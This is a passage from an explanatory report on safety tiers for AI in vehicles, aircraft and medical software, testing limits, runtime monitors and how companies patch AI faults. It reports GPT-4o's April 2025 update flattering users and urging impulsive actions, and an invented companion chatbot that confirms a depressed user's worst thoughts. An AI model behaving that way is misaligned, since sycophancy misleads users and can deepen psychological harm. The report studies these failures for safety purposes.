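Annex I has two parts. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A, such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to products in Section B, including cars and aircraft, and each sector's own law is meant to supply the detailed requirements. The driverless taxi belongs to Section B. Its driving software can meet the Act's definition of a safety component, but the taxi company should look to vehicle law for most of its obligations.

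The 2026 amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B to avoid overlapping rules. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* points out that the protection moves to another law. The Commission must add AI requirements to the machinery regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. In the meantime, a manufacturer can rely on standards written for the AI Act. However, only one harmonised standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to Marcelin's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service.

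The high-risk rules start on two dates, which the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. This list has its own safety components, including AI that helps to manage road traffic or the supply of water and gas.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products covered by Annex I.

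A system lawfully on the market before its compliance date can stay there without meeting the new requirements, and the company can keep selling units of the same model. A significant design change ends this exemption. A lift maker may keep the exemption for years, but a company that regularly redesigns its software could lose it with one update.

This test doesn't apply to the companion chatbot, because it is a stand-alone phone app and not a component of a lift or a toy. The test could apply if the maker put the same language model in a talking bear or sold the app as a medical device.

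### Four systems of tiers

Industries developed their tiers separately. The table shows what each depends on:

| Field and standard | Tiers, from lowest to highest | What decides the tier |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial equipment, IEC 61508 | SIL 1 to 4 | How much the function must reduce the risk |
| Road vehicles, ISO 26262 | ASIL A to D | Severity, exposure and controllability |
| Aircraft software, DO-178C | Level E to A | The worst effect of a failure on the aircraft and the people in it |
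| Medical software, IEC 62304 | Class A to C | The worst injury that a failure could contribute to |

The letter A marks the lowest ASIL and the lowest medical class, but the highest aviation level. A supplier that advertises "level A software" should therefore say which standard it means.

**SIL** stands for safety integrity level. The engineer compares how often an accident would happen without the safety function with how often the company is prepared to tolerate one. Suppose that pressure in a chemical tank would rise to a fatal level once in 10 years, and that the tolerable frequency is once in 20,000 years. An automatic valve must then work on all but 1 in 2,000 occasions:

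10 / 20,000 = 1/2,000

That is SIL 3, which allows between 1 failure in 1,000 demands and 1 in 10,000. This scale is for functions that act rarely, like the valve. For functions that work continuously or act often, such as a control that keeps a machine's speed within limits, the standard uses dangerous failures per hour:

| Tier | Dangerous failures per hour | Roughly one in |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to 1 million hours |
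| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 million to 10 million hours |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 million to 100 million hours |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 100 million to 1 billion hours |

These figures mainly apply to hardware that wears out at random, though people often read them as failure rates for software. A software bug is there from the first day and causes a failure whenever the right conditions arise. For software, the standard instead prescribes methods of design, review and testing, which become stricter as the SIL rises. Its 2010 edition recommends against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

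In aviation, the software level depends on how serious the effects of a failure could be. If a failure could bring down the aircraft, the software is normally Level A. If it could seriously injure a few people or leave the crew barely able to cope, the software is Level B. The scale runs down to Level E, where a failure has no effect on safety. For large aircraft, a catastrophic failure must be no more likely than about one in a billion flight hours. The software level sets how much work is required, from 26 objectives at Level D to 71 at Level A, but meeting them isn't meant to prove that failure rate. At Level A, an independent person has to check 30 of the objectives.

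**Medical software classes** depend on the harm that could follow if the software failed, after allowing for safeguards outside the software. The engineer assumes that it will fail, however unlikely that is. Class A means there is no unacceptable risk of injury, Class B means an injury is possible but wouldn't be serious, and Class C means death or serious injury is possible. A program that calculates radiation doses would be Class C even if it had worked perfectly for ten years, but the class can be lower if a separate mechanical device makes an overdose impossible. Medical-device law has a different set of classes for whole devices.

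### An ASIL with and without a driver

The automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) is the most useful of these systems for seeing what autonomy changes, because one of its three inputs is whether people can still prevent the accident.

- **Severity** runs from S1 (light or moderate injuries) to S3 (injuries that a person may not survive).
- **Exposure** runs from E1 (a situation that most drivers meet less than once a year) to E4 (one that comes up on almost every drive).
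- **Controllability** runs from C1 (at least 99% of people could avoid the harm) to C3 (fewer than 90% could).

If any input is rated zero, for example because nobody can get hurt, the function needs no ASIL. Otherwise, ISO 26262 gives the result in a table, but adding the three numbers gives the same result. A total of 10 is ASIL D, 9 is C, 8 is B and 7 is A. Anything lower needs only the company's normal quality management.

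Suppose a fault makes a car steer at normal road speed into a lane closed for roadworks, where people are working. Being hit at that speed could kill, so the severity is S3. The invented taxi's main scenario ended in a broken thigh bone, but the ASIL should reflect how severe this kind of collision could plausibly be. If the average driver passes occupied roadworks about once a month, the exposure is E3.

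In an ordinary car with steering assistance, a driver with both hands on the wheel would see the cones and brake. If more than 90% of drivers but fewer than 99% would manage it, controllability is C2. In the taxi, the passenger sits in the back and may be reading, and remote staff can't react within two seconds. The road worker might jump aside, and the standard allows an engineer to count that. But the engineer shouldn't expect nine in ten workers with their backs to the traffic to do so, so controllability becomes C3.

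| Vehicle | Inputs | Total | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car with an attentive driver | S3, E3, C2 | 8 | ASIL B |
| Driverless taxi, same exposure | S3, E3, C3 | 9 | ASIL C |
| Driverless taxi that meets roadworks on almost every trip | S3, E4, C3 | 10 | ASIL D |

Removing the driver raises the tier by one step, even though the fault, the speed and the worker are the same. A busy taxi may also encounter far more roadworks than a private car, which adds another step. The hardware target for ASIL D is less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, ten times stricter than for B or C. ASIL D also has stricter design and testing requirements.

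ISO 26262 covers only malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a bug that stops the software from doing what its designers specified. This limitation matters a great deal for AI. The taxi may enter the work zone while every part works as designed, because its software isn't good enough at recognising widely spaced cones. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers such hazards but has no tiers. A taxi company could therefore apply ASIL D correctly to its brakes and computers and still have no tier for its most worrying hazard.

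### Why learned software fits badly

The tiers depend on a written specification of what the software must do, so that a reviewer can check each line of code against a requirement. Nobody can fully describe what a closed road looks like, so developers collect thousands of pictures and let the training process find a pattern. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki raised this objection in their 2017 analysis of ISO 26262, noting that a training set is always an incomplete specification. For example, the software may have learned to identify closed roads by their orange cones, and nobody will find out until it encounters a closure marked with white tape.

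Some of the prescribed tests are also of little use for neural networks. At the highest tiers, engineers must show that their tests exercised every branch of the code and every condition that affects a decision. In conventional software, this finds untested behaviour. But a neural network mostly repeats the same multiplications for every picture, so a handful of pictures can exercise nearly all of its code. Its learned behaviour is stored in millions of numbers, which these tests don't examine.

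Redundancy also protects less against a neural network's errors than against brake failure. Separate brake circuits rarely fail together by chance, but two copies of one network will misread the same road closure at the same moment, and so will every other taxi in the fleet. Different networks trained on similar data may well make the same mistakes.

A further problem is that retraining a network to recognise white tape may change how it responds to a parked lorry, so in principle the company has to test everything again. When a programmer corrects one function in ordinary software, an engineer can often show which other functions the change affects.

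### How much testing would be enough

If reviewers can't establish that a learned function is safe by reading it, the company could try to establish it by running the function for long enough. The mathematics here is short. Suppose dangerous failures happen at random, at a constant rate of one in ten million hours, the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3. The probability of seeing none in *T* hours is:

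e^(−T / 10,000,000)

To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is lower than this, the company needs a test so long that a system at exactly this rate would have only a 5% chance of passing without a failure:

T = 10,000,000 × ln 20 = about 30 million hours

One unit running day and night would need about 3,400 years to complete the test. The calculation uses the same rule of three as the earlier one for clinical trials, with hours in place of patients. If one dangerous failure occurs during the test, the requirement rises to about 47 million hours. Showing that a system meets the aviation target of one failure per billion hours would take about 3 billion hours without a failure.

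Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion about conventional software in 1993, arguing that testing alone can't show that a system meets the extremely low failure rates some critical uses need. Developers of conventional software therefore rely heavily on evidence about how people designed and checked it, but learned software lacks that evidence.

A fleet of about 3,400 taxis running continuously would collect 30 million hours in a year. But the calculation assumes that the software and the conditions stay the same. If the company releases a new version every month, each version gets only about 2.5 million hours, and even a month without failures would only support a claim of at most one failure per roughly 830,000 hours. The company can reasonably argue that most of the old evidence still applies to the new version, but that argument rests on engineering judgement, not statistics.

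### What Waymo's 270 million miles can show

Waymo, the American driverless-taxi company, has the largest published record. It analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in November 2026.

Injury crashes are common enough for a statistical comparison. Suppose, using invented round numbers, that human drivers would have had 1,000 such crashes over the same distance and Waymo's cars had 180, a reduction of 82%. Chance could easily have made the 180 anything from about 155 to 208, which would put the reduction between 79% and 85%, so random variation can't explain a difference of that size. It is less certain that the human comparison is fair and that an outside group would have made the same choices, since this is the company's own analysis. But only a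 large bias could account for the whole reduction, so the record is good evidence that these cars, on these streets, hurt people less often than human drivers do.

The same miles are much weaker evidence about deaths. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate was below the American average of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Waymo's fleet has driven almost exactly that far, but in San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car hit a row of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. The Waymo was not at fault, but the death still counts in this comparison because the human average includes crashes involving drivers who were not at fault. Counting one death raises the requirement to about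 435 million miles.

The miles also do not establish a high safety tier. At an assumed average of 15 miles per hour, they amount to 18 million hours. Even with no dangerous failures, that would show only that the failure rate was below one in 6 million hours, which falls within SIL 2. To show that it met ASIL D's hardware target, the fleet would need about 300 million hours, or 4.5 billion miles, without a dangerous failure. The comparison is also somewhat imprecise, because a crash count includes crashes that other people caused and leaves out dangerous failures that hurt nobody.

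A good average also doesn't show that a system handles a particular hazard safely. A fleet can have a very good record overall and still handle closed roads badly, because they make up so little of the driving. Several Waymo cars entered a freeway construction closure without a collision, and California barred the company from freeways in November 2026 despite its crash record. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022) that being safer than the average human driver is not sufficient if the technology shifts risk onto a vulnerable group, such as pedestrians. For the invented taxi, that group would be road workers. The taxi company should therefore publish how often its cars enter closed roads and how many closures they pass, as well as its crashes.

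### New standards for learned systems

Standards bodies have responded with documents that mostly try to replace the missing evidence and leave the old tiers in place.

**ISO/PAS 8800** (2024) covers AI in road vehicles and builds on both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. A company has to derive safety requirements for the learned part, show that its data cover the situations the car will drive in, and keep monitoring after release. It then puts all this into an assurance argument, a structured case for why the evidence is enough. For the taxi, the requirement might be to detect a closure with cones up to 15 metres apart, at night and in rain, and the company would need pictures of each combination.

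The main objection is that the document sets no thresholds, such as how many pictures of cones are enough or what miss rate is acceptable at ASIL D, so two companies could both follow it and accept very different risks. Its defenders can answer that no single number would suit both a parking aid and a driverless taxi. That seems right, but it leaves a heavy burden on whoever reviews the safety argument. The document is also a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish faster than a full standard and with less agreement.

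**ISO/IEC TR 5469** (2024) applies across industries and sorts AI in two ways. Usage levels describe what the AI does, from making decisions within a safety function to having no influence on safety at all. Technology classes describe how well anyone can check it:

- Class I can meet existing safety standards.
- Class II can't fully meet them, but extra measures can make up for the gaps.
- Class III has no known set of measures that would be enough.

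This classification is helpful because it allows the answer "not yet". A small decision tree that warns of a worn bearing may be Class I, and a large language model that controls a chemical plant would at present probably be Class III. Deep networks for recognising road closures fall somewhere between, where the report is least definite. As a technical report, it offers guidance but sets no requirements, so a company can't be certified against it. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn the guidance into requirements. That would fix the report's main weakness, but the committee would have to decide which extra measures are enough for Class II, and engineers disagree on this.

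**EASA**, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has gone furthest in describing what should replace the checking of code. In its machine learning guidance (second version, March 2024), EASA calls this "learning assurance". The applicant defines the exact conditions in which the system may operate, shows that the data represent them, and verifies the trained model separately from the training process. EASA's three AI levels are easy to confuse with software levels. They describe how much authority the human keeps, not how bad a failure would be, and run from assistance (Level 1) through teamwork (Level 2) to advanced automation (Level 3).

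The 2024 guidance covers only Levels 1 and 2, and it excludes systems that continue to learn in service. Critics can fairly say that it leaves out the systems that most need guidance, but this restriction is also a strength, because EASA doesn't claim to know how to approve a passenger aircraft with nobody in charge. A harder problem is that applicants have to show that their data are complete, but they can only list the conditions that somebody has thought of.

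### Limiting the learned part with a simple monitor

Another response is to back up the learned part with a much simpler controller instead of trying to prove that the learned part is safe. Lui Sha described the idea in 2001 in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. A complicated controller normally runs the system, and a monitor switches to the simple one when the complicated one is about to leave safe limits. Engineers have to verify only the monitor and the simple controller to the full standard.

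ISO 26262 allows an ASIL D requirement to be split between two sufficiently independent parts, such as a learned component and a monitor. If the monitor meets ASIL D by itself, the learned component may need only normal quality management.

The arithmetic shows why engineers like the idea. Suppose the taxi's learned software proposes a dangerous move once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor misses 1 dangerous move in 100,000:

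1/1,000 × 1/100,000 = 1/100,000,000 per hour

Testing can support both figures without taking 34,000 years. The first needs about 3,000 hours of driving without a dangerous proposal. The second needs about 300,000 varied trials without a miss, which a company can run in simulation.

The multiplication works only if the monitor's misses are independent of the software's mistakes. Suppose that 1 in 100 of the dangerous proposals comes in heavy rain, which also blinds the monitor:

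1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000 per hour

The result is a thousand times worse. Finding such shared causes takes much more care than the multiplication suggests.

A monitor also has to be simple enough to verify but capable enough to recognise danger, and these aims conflict. For the taxi, a monitor that uses laser distance sensors could brake for any solid object ahead, including a road worker, without identifying it. This would probably prevent the broken leg in the main scenario. It might not prevent the accident in which the taxi drops into an open trench, because a trench isn't a solid object. The monitor also couldn't recognise a closure from a line of cones unless the company gave it learned vision, which would make the monitor itself hard to verify.

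Braking isn't always safe. A monitor that stops the taxi too readily may cause a car behind to hit it, or leave it blocking a fire engine. An aircraft can't stop in flight. The company should therefore count the monitor's false alarms as a hazard with its own scenario.

### The missing tier for psychological harm

IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 both define harm to include damage to people's health, which could in principle cover mental illness, but their severity scales don't cover it. ISO 26262's severity classes for cars draw on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which trauma doctors use to grade wounds and fractures, and which has no entry for a depression that keeps somebody off work for eight months.

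The companion chatbot's ASIL depends entirely on a severity grade that the standard gives no way to choose. The user talks to the chatbot most evenings, so exposure is E4. A depressed user is poorly placed to notice the hazard, so controllability is C3. Those two grades add up to 7 points before severity is counted. The result is ASIL B if an assessor grades the depression as S1, and ASIL D if they grade it as S3.

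A suicide has severity S3, but the company couldn't use an ASIL D rating to decide what to do. The required methods include fault-tolerant hardware and exhaustive code checks, and a chatbot can meet all these requirements and still agree with a user who says their friends only put up with them. A simple monitor is also hard to imagine, because the harm may build up over weeks of messages that each look harmless.

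Medical software comes closest to an exception. IEC 62304 defines a serious injury as an injury or illness that, among other things, threatens life or causes permanent impairment. If a therapy chatbot is a medical device and a fault could contribute to a suicide, it would naturally fall into Class C. A long depression from which the patient fully recovers is harder to classify. If the same chatbot is sold as a companion, it doesn't need a class.

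The AI Act's test covers more kinds of harm than the engineering scales here. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission counts psychological trauma as harm to health if it significantly affects a person's ability to perform ordinary tasks. A language model in a talking toy bear could therefore count as a safety component because it might harm a child psychologically, and none of the engineering tiers would fit it.

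A chatbot company can still borrow the principle that more severe harm requires more work before release. Using the severity scale suggested earlier for psychological harm, it might require any change that could affect a level 3 or 4 scenario to pass simulated conversations lasting several weeks, and then a review by two clinicians outside the product team. A change that could cause only brief distress might need only an ordinary test. This scheme has no official standing, and nobody has shown how much such tests reduce harm, so the company shouldn't advertise the result as a safety integrity level.

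## Judging whether the fault can be patched

A company can build and test its product to the right tier and still find a fault once people are using it. It then has to decide whether a patch is enough. Companies can patch AI products much faster than they can repair a kettle or a car's brakes, but they have more trouble telling whether the repair has worked.

### Kinds of patch

The quickest patch for a chatbot is a change to its system prompt, the hidden instructions that the model receives before each conversation. The company might add "do not agree when users run themselves down". This doesn't change the trained model, so the old tendency may return in a long conversation. A filter is a separate program that checks messages and blocks or replaces some of them. Retraining changes the model itself by giving it examples of better behaviour. The company can also return to an earlier version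 (a rollback). Carmakers can send new software to vehicles wirelessly (an over-the-air update).

The times below are rough and assume that the company already knows what to change.

| Patch | Time needed | What it leaves uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Changed instructions | Hours | The model's underlying tendency |
| Added filter | Days | Whatever the filter misses; it may also block harmless messages |
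| Return to an earlier version | About a day, if the company kept that version | Faults that the earlier version already had |
| Retraining | Weeks or months | Situations that the new examples don't cover |
| Over-the-air vehicle update | Days or weeks to reach a fleet, after writing and testing | Cars that don't install it, and limits of the sensors |

OpenAI used two of these patches on consecutive days in April 2025. It had just updated GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline. The update reached all users on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the system prompt late that night and on Monday began a rollback that took about 24 hours. Free users got the old version back first,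 and paying users got it later on Tuesday, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). The flattering version was therefore in general use for about four days.

The rollback removed only what the update had added. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time before the update, so the older version probably flattered users to some degree too. Users also lost whatever improvements the update had brought.

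### Code faults and learned behaviour

If a billing program charges customers twice, an engineer can find the faulty line of code, correct it and run the same purchase again. A learned behaviour can't be fixed this way because no single line produces it. Suppose the companion chatbot's maker retrains it on conversations in which users write that their friends only put up with them. The chatbot may learn to disagree with that sentence, yet still agree when the user puts the same thought into a poem or writes it after two hundred other messages. Transluce's simulations provide a real example, in which newer models had trouble with suicide in fiction.

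Driving software can have the same problem with road conditions. In April 2026 six Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix, and on 18 May seven drove between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco. Waymo told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, that the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). Between 16 and 29 June, Waymo sent its cars new software to improve recognition and correct the priorities. It began returning to freeways on 25 June.

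The incursions started again in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none involving a collision or injury. It isn't clear whether they had the same cause as the spring incidents. The June patch may have prevented other incidents, but it did not remove the hazard.

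### Five tests

A company can call a fault patchable if it passes these tests, which have no official standing:

1. The company knows the cause.
2. Engineers can reproduce the fault.
3. The fix reaches every copy of the product.
4. Tests show that the fix works and breaks nothing else.
5. The risk while people wait for the fix is tolerable.

A fault that fails one of these tests may still be worth patching, but the company then needs a further measure, such as removing a feature or taking the product offline.

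### Finding the cause and reproducing the fault

Engineers could locate the cause of the fault behind Waymo's school-bus recall. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped and then drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. An older software feature kept cars from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August then changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour, and the software began to treat the waiting car as an obstacle to the bus.

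The first known incident was on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and all 3,067 affected cars had the correction by 17 November, eight weeks after that first incident.

A fault can have causes besides the one already found. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to this behaviour. By then, Austin's school district had documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools another six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Some of the other violations probably had a different cause, which this patch would not have corrected.

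A company usually needs to know the cause of a fault to patch it, but a rollback is the main exception. When OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update, it had only an early theory that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had combined to produce the flattery. One of them rewarded the model for replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Because the fault had arrived with a known update, OpenAI could remove the fault without knowing which change had caused it. It would need to know that before releasing the same improvements again.

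Reproducing a chatbot's fault takes repeated attempts, because the same message can produce different replies. Suppose a harmful reply appears in 1 of 20 attempts. An engineer who tries once has a 95% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and needs about 60 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once:

1 − 0.95^59 = 95%

The engineer also needs the original model version, instructions and stored memories, so the company should save them before it patches anything. Another reason to save them is that the law may forbid the company from altering evidence of a serious incident.

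### Reaching every copy

A hosted chatbot is easy to patch because the company changes its own servers. Customers' cars are harder to reach. In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars to improve the controls on Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers and keeps speed while the driver watches the road. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 1,821,966 cars (90%) had the remedy in the first quarterly count, for early 2024. By the end of 2025 the count was 2,007,492 (98.8%), which is very good for a car recall, though 23,728 cars still lacked the remedy.

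Regulators can't always tell which cars have an update. NHTSA has also investigated crashes in poor visibility involving Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced driver-assistance system. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) says Tesla had updated its software for detecting poor camera visibility, but that the agency did not know when the update went out or which vehicles had it. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected 3 of the 9 crashes NHTSA identified.

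The maker of a model with published weights cannot patch a fault in the copies that other people have downloaded, because it has no access to them. It can publish a corrected version, but everyone who has the old one must hear about it and choose to switch. Many will have trained their copy further or compressed it to run on a laptop, and would have to do that work again. Some will prefer the faulty version, especially if the fault is a missing safeguard. Anyone with the corrected weights can also train the correction out.

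Runway, which makes AI video tools, took down its copy of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 in August 2024, but other people's copies remained available. After OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute pointed out that it could not have done so with an open model.

Published weights protect users from bad updates. The model's maker can't change a copy that someone else runs, for example by making it more flattering, and a company can test a new version for a month before switching. If the companion chatbot ran on published weights, the app company could patch the copy on its own servers, even though the model's maker couldn't. The risk file should therefore name the company that would make the patch.

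### Checking that the fix worked

Waymo wrote to Austin's school district on 5 November 2025 that software updates were in place. The district replied that five more violations had followed, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of those cars may not have had the update yet, because it didn't reach all of them until 17 November. Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025) reports another citation on 1 December, which that delay can't explain. The district had documented 23 incidents by late January, according to Education Week (2026).

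One of the later incidents shows that a harm can recur after a successful patch. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a Waymo car in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car stopped for the bus, and its software prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. The software fault that Waymo had corrected may have played no part, but the children faced the same danger.

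In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified came after the update was complete. Waymo has replied that it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

The incident rate may have fallen even if most incidents came after the patch, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks before the update was complete. If, to use invented figures, there were 18 incidents in those nine weeks and 20 in the next 20 weeks of school, most would have come after the patch, but the rate would have halved from two a week to one. If the fleet was also growing, the rate per car would have fallen by more than half. But one incident a week is too many for a fault that the company has declared corrected, so NHTSA has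 good reason to ask what caused the later incidents.

Its inquiry into Tesla's Autopilot remedy raises similar questions. Before the recall, NHTSA had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers played an apparent role, according to NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024). Tesla's update made the warnings larger, checked drivers' attention more strictly and suspended Autopilot for a week if a driver repeatedly ignored the warnings. NHTSA opened the inquiry on 25 April 2024, little more than four months after the recall. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists its concerns:

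- Cars with the remedy had been in 20 crashes of the types it had investigated before.
- When testers covered the camera that watches the driver, they found no difference between old and new software in when the warnings began.
- One part of the remedy was off by default, and drivers who turned it on could turn it off again, even while driving.

Twenty crashes among nearly two million cars don't show that the remedy failed, since nobody knows how many there would have been without it. The camera test is better evidence because it compares the two versions directly, though only in one condition. The optional setting is a design flaw in the patch, because a fix for inattentive drivers shouldn't depend on those drivers finding a menu. Tesla could have seen this without any crash data.

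A company also has to check for new faults. Before the GPT-4o launch, OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. Some of its expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but ordinary users in a small trial liked it, and OpenAI went ahead. It now says this was the wrong decision and that it will let such concerns block a launch.

### The risk while waiting

Waymo announced two recalls on 20 November 2026, each of which seems to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerned intersections where police direct traffic by hand, and Waymo had already completed that update on 6 November. The other concerned closed freeway lanes, and Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the company was still working on a remedy. There was still none when Rivers wrote on 30 November. Waymo is keeping its cars off freeways until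 it has one, which protects the people at risk in the meantime.

Waymo had been less cautious about school buses. Austin's school district asked it to stop driving during the hours when children were getting on and off. Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked whether it had stopped or planned to. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo refused to suspend service because it believed the update was sufficient. In its favour, no car had hit anyone in these incidents, and human drivers pass school buses illegally too. But pausing for a few hours a day would have cost only some fares, and the company had little evidence yet that the patch worked.

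### The two invented products

| Test | Companion chatbot | Driverless taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Known cause | Partly: it could be the model, the stored conversations or both | Mostly: widely spaced cones, and a map that shows an open road |
| Reproducible | Only in long simulated conversations | Yes, on a test track or in simulation |
| Reaches every copy | Yes | Yes, because the company owns every car |
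| Works and breaks nothing else | Hard to show | Possible, for closures that engineers think to test |
| Tolerable wait | Depends on the number of users | No, unless the cars avoid roadworks |

The chatbot company can narrow down the cause by running the same simulated conversations with the memory feature on and off. If the harmful agreement mostly disappears without memory, the company can fix the feature on its own. Otherwise it needs help from the firm that supplies the model.

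Testing the patch takes longer. In the fatal scenario, the chatbot repeatedly confirmed the worst thoughts of 1 user in 100. To show with 95% confidence that the patch has brought this rate below 1 in 1,000, the company must simulate weeks of conversation with each of about 3,000 users and find no failures. It also has to check that the new version isn't so cold that lonely users leave. Even then, real users may write things that no simulation included.

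For the cost of waiting, take the earlier figure of 1 user in 1,000 who becomes depressed, and assume that these illnesses are spread evenly over two years of use. If the patch takes 30 days and the app has 100,000 users:

100,000 × 1/1,000 × 30/730 = about 4 people

With 100 million users it would be about 4,100. The risk level is the same in both cases, but a small company could perhaps defend a wait that a very large one could not. The company could change the instructions to reduce the harm in the meantime, as long as it keeps working on the cause.

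Now suppose the taxi fleet enters closed roads twice a week, that 1 in 50 of these incursions injures a worker, and that the patch will take six weeks. The chance of at least one injury before it arrives is:

1 − (49/50)^12 = about 22%

That is too high when the company could route its cars around roadworks. The incursions also show that the original estimate was wrong. At this rate, a fleet of 1,000 cars would injure about ten workers in five years, or 1 for every 100 cars, whereas the risk file estimated 1 in 8,000. The risk level rises from high to serious.

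### Updates that a regulator approves in advance

A regulator can allow quick updates without giving up control, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does with medical devices. A company normally has to submit a new application before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has also let the FDA approve some changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan.

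The FDA's December 2024 guidance recommends that these plans for AI devices include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Suppose a program that finds fractures on X-rays does badly on images from a new brand of scanner. A plan could let the company retrain the program on such images and release the new version if it finds at least 95% of the fractures in a fixed test set and does no worse on older scanners. The company can't use the plan to make the program look for tumours, because that would be a new use.

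These plans make a company write down the criteria a change must pass before it has results it might want to defend, which would help any AI company. But they cover only changes that someone foresaw, and urgent patches often fix problems nobody expected. Under a separate FDA rule, fixing a code error generally needs no new application if the change only returns the software to its approved specification. This rule is harder to apply to learned behaviour, because the specification may never have described that behaviour.

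Data on recalls suggest that testing before release misses many faults. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Patel and colleagues (2025) examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them accounted for 182 recalls, most often for errors in diagnosis or measurement, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Devices without reported clinical validation had more recalls. Some of these devices are whole scanners, whose faults may have been unrelated to AI, and the FDA counts software corrections as recalls. The figures therefore don't show how many AI faults a patch can correct.

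### Do fast updates make a product safer?

The case for fast updates is strong when a harm is immediate and easy to notice. The taxi fault in the earlier example injured 20 people a day, and the company stopped it after two days. If each car had needed a workshop visit and this had taken 60 days instead of one, with the cars still running in the meantime, the total would have risen from 40 people to:

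20 × (0 + 1 + 60) = 1,220 people

Ordinary goods have no equivalent. A manufacturer of faulty kettles may never reach most of the people who own one.

Patching quickly helps much less with slow harms. The chatbot in the same example harmed one person a day for 160 days, and patching took only the last 10. If it had taken one day, 151 people would still have been harmed. Even for crashes, a company can be slow to start work on a patch. Tesla began work on its visibility update on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash in NHTSA's file.

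Updates also create faults. The school-bus behaviour and GPT-4o's flattery both came from updates, and each reached a great many people within weeks or days. A kettle doesn't have this risk, because its maker doesn't change it after it is sold.

The claim that easy patching encourages early release has some support in economics. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006) models a software company that can correct its product after selling it. One patch serves every customer, so the larger the market, the more the company gains by releasing early with more bugs. Customers also benefit from getting the software sooner, and a monopolist in the model releases its product later and with fewer bugs than would be best for society. This reasoning applies better to a spreadsheet than to a driverless taxi, because a road worker the taxi might hit gets no benefit from an early release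 and never agreed to the bugs.

There is little direct evidence that AI companies release products too early because they can patch them later. OpenAI launched the flattering update despite its testers' doubts, but it blames its reliance on favourable user data and doesn't mention how easily it could roll the update back. The incentive is still plausible, and a company can guard against it by deciding how much testing a change needs before considering how quickly it could reverse it. Fast patching justifies lighter testing only for harms that appear immediately, that the company would notice immediately and that people recover from. The taxi fails the last condition because a collision can kill, and the companion chatbot doesn't reliably meet any of them.

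## Deciding whether to restrict, suspend or withdraw the product

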